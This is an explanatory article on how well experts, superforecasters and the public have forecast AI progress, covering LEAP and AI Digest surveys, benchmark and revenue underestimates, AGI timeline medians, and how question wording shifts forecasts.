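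Participants could see the current score on each benchmark, but forecasters who know only what a task involves have much less information. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave seven PhD students written descriptions of tests and asked them to predict how accurately an existing model would do on each. Their 140 predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, only slightly better than the 21.7 points they would have been off by if they had always guessed the average score. The pilot was small and didn't involve forecasting over time, but it suggests that a task's description is much less useful to forecasters than a record of past scores.

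AI Digest's survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three levels. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by. The fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

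### LEAP and the questions for 2026

FRI now runs monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public through a project called LEAP (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The second survey had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

LEAP's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

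That conclusion depends on only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment under FRI's post. Before GPT-5.2, four models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 only about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the result is compatible with true rates from roughly 15% to 58%. The benchmark's problems also change over time, so later scores could be lower. FRI says the question will still resolve at 33% or higher.

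This is only a partial result for 2026, and AI Digest can't score its 2026 survey until the year ends. LEAP's other questions should eventually allow a fuller comparison between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found that experts expected much faster progress than the public did, but slower progress than the leaders of the main AI companies did. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress.

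The public isn't always the most cautious group. LEAP also asked when there would be three companies, each worth at least $10 billion and with no more than five full-time employees. The median forecast was 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

### How far the underestimation extends

Most of the misses on capability benchmarks have been underestimates. Forecasters may underestimate AI progress in general, or only how fast scores rise once developers start working on a particular test.

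Underestimates of revenue are good evidence of a wider bias, because customers have to find a product useful enough to pay for it. AI Digest's respondents expected much faster AI progress than most people do, yet they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. The total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Applying the median forecast's implied growth to that figure gives about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

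Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament also seem to have underestimated the inputs to AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* converts their answers into growth rates. For algorithmic progress, the superforecasters' range was about 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold a year, and the range for the experts, some of whom were from outside AI, was 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 give about threefold a year. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6–11% a year and the experts by 6–20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91%. Spending has since grown rapidly. Developers training for a test can't explain these errors. The errors aren't independent of those in the benchmark forecasts, though, because people who expect little investment will also tend to expect low benchmark scores.

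Other measures moved more slowly than people expected. Of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, only accuracy on altered images, a test of reliability, fell short of the 2022 forecast. Public concern grew much less than AI Digest's respondents predicted. In OpenAI's and Google's data on real research tasks, AI was much less reliable than forecasters had inferred from benchmarks.

People also underestimated revenue and probably investment, so the bias doesn't seem to be limited to benchmarks that developers train for. But the evidence doesn't support adding the same correction to every AI forecast. Forecasts of how many firms use AI would be a useful further test, because adoption depends on habits and management as well as on what AI can do, but AI Digest's survey didn't ask for them.

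AI Digest's results also suggest that some forecasters have corrected the bias. Its median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. But AI Digest's forecasters were different people from those in the 2022 tournament and LEAP, so we can't tell whether forecasters learned from earlier misses or AI Digest attracted people who already expected rapid progress.

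### Dates for general AI

The table gives medians from several groups, each for its own version of general AI.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert in LEAP's eighth survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. LEAP counts AI as AGI only if it does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The surveys of AI researchers include one by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, and a later one by Katja Grace and colleagues of the research project AI Impacts. Sarma and colleagues summarise the later survey. The Metaculus medians are from its July 2026 question list.

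| Forecasters | What they were dating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2019 | Machines can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |
| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | High-level machine intelligence | By 2030 |
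| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |

LEAP's dates look similar to those of the AI researchers, but they apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the median expert's 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40% by that year. The overall median is therefore later than 2050. (Medians from a group don't multiply exactly, so this is approximate.)

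These dates are also not very stable. The AI researchers' median for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys a year apart. Metaculus's dates have moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that its medians had fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, which put them around 2030. By July 2026, its median for the first general AI system was more than two years later than that.

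In 2025, some individuals also moved their forecasts to later dates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that its author lowered the probability of AI being able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

### The effect of wording

The 69-year gap between the median forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor is surprising because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation. Full automation must therefore be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by any given date, so its median can't be later.

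Sarma and colleagues explain the gap between the task and occupation forecasts by saying that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines, which would make a later date for occupations consistent with an earlier one for tasks. But Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe the two questions in Grace's 2016 survey as logically equivalent, and the median forecasts there were 45 years away for tasks and 120 for occupations. Respondents may have imagined whole jobs disappearing when asked about occupations, but only a capable machine when asked about tasks.

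Forecasts also depend on how people are asked to state their answer. Some surveys ask for the probability of general AI within a given number of years, and others ask how many years it will take to reach a given probability. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for years produced waits 57% shorter, so a wait of 40 years under the first format would be about 17 years under the second.

A small change in the threshold can have a similar effect. In their own 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a median forecast of 25 years until AI systems could together do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and 50 years until they could do 99%. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the hardest tasks may take much longer, but we can't combine surveys with different thresholds as if they all estimated the same date.

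Narrow questions can also be ambiguous about what counts, though less so than broad ones. Soon after Steinhardt's 2023 deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when allowed to run code, but his rules didn't allow calculators. The Millennium Prize question in LEAP's second survey counts AI that substantially assists in solving a problem as well as AI that solves one, so a high probability isn't necessarily a forecast that AI will do it alone. Clear rules can settle such cases in advance, but they are much harder to write for a question about "every task".

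### From narrow results to broad dates

So far, accuracy on narrow questions has been little help in choosing between broad forecasts. In FRI's tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

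People who agree about next year's benchmarks can still disagree about what the results mean. Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, AI researchers' median date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while their median for general AI hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060. Zhang and colleagues also questioned 49 people who had answered in 2016, and their date for general AI moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. The surveyed researchers apparently thought progress in writing was weak evidence about the remaining obstacles to general AI.

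METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters which narrow results would change a broad forecast, the chance that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the median estimate would rise to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Beating people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks would make little difference, because many of the forecasters already expected AI to saturate that benchmark by 2027. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the human level on the five of RE-Bench's seven problems that were tested, but these forecasters had already largely accounted for such a result.
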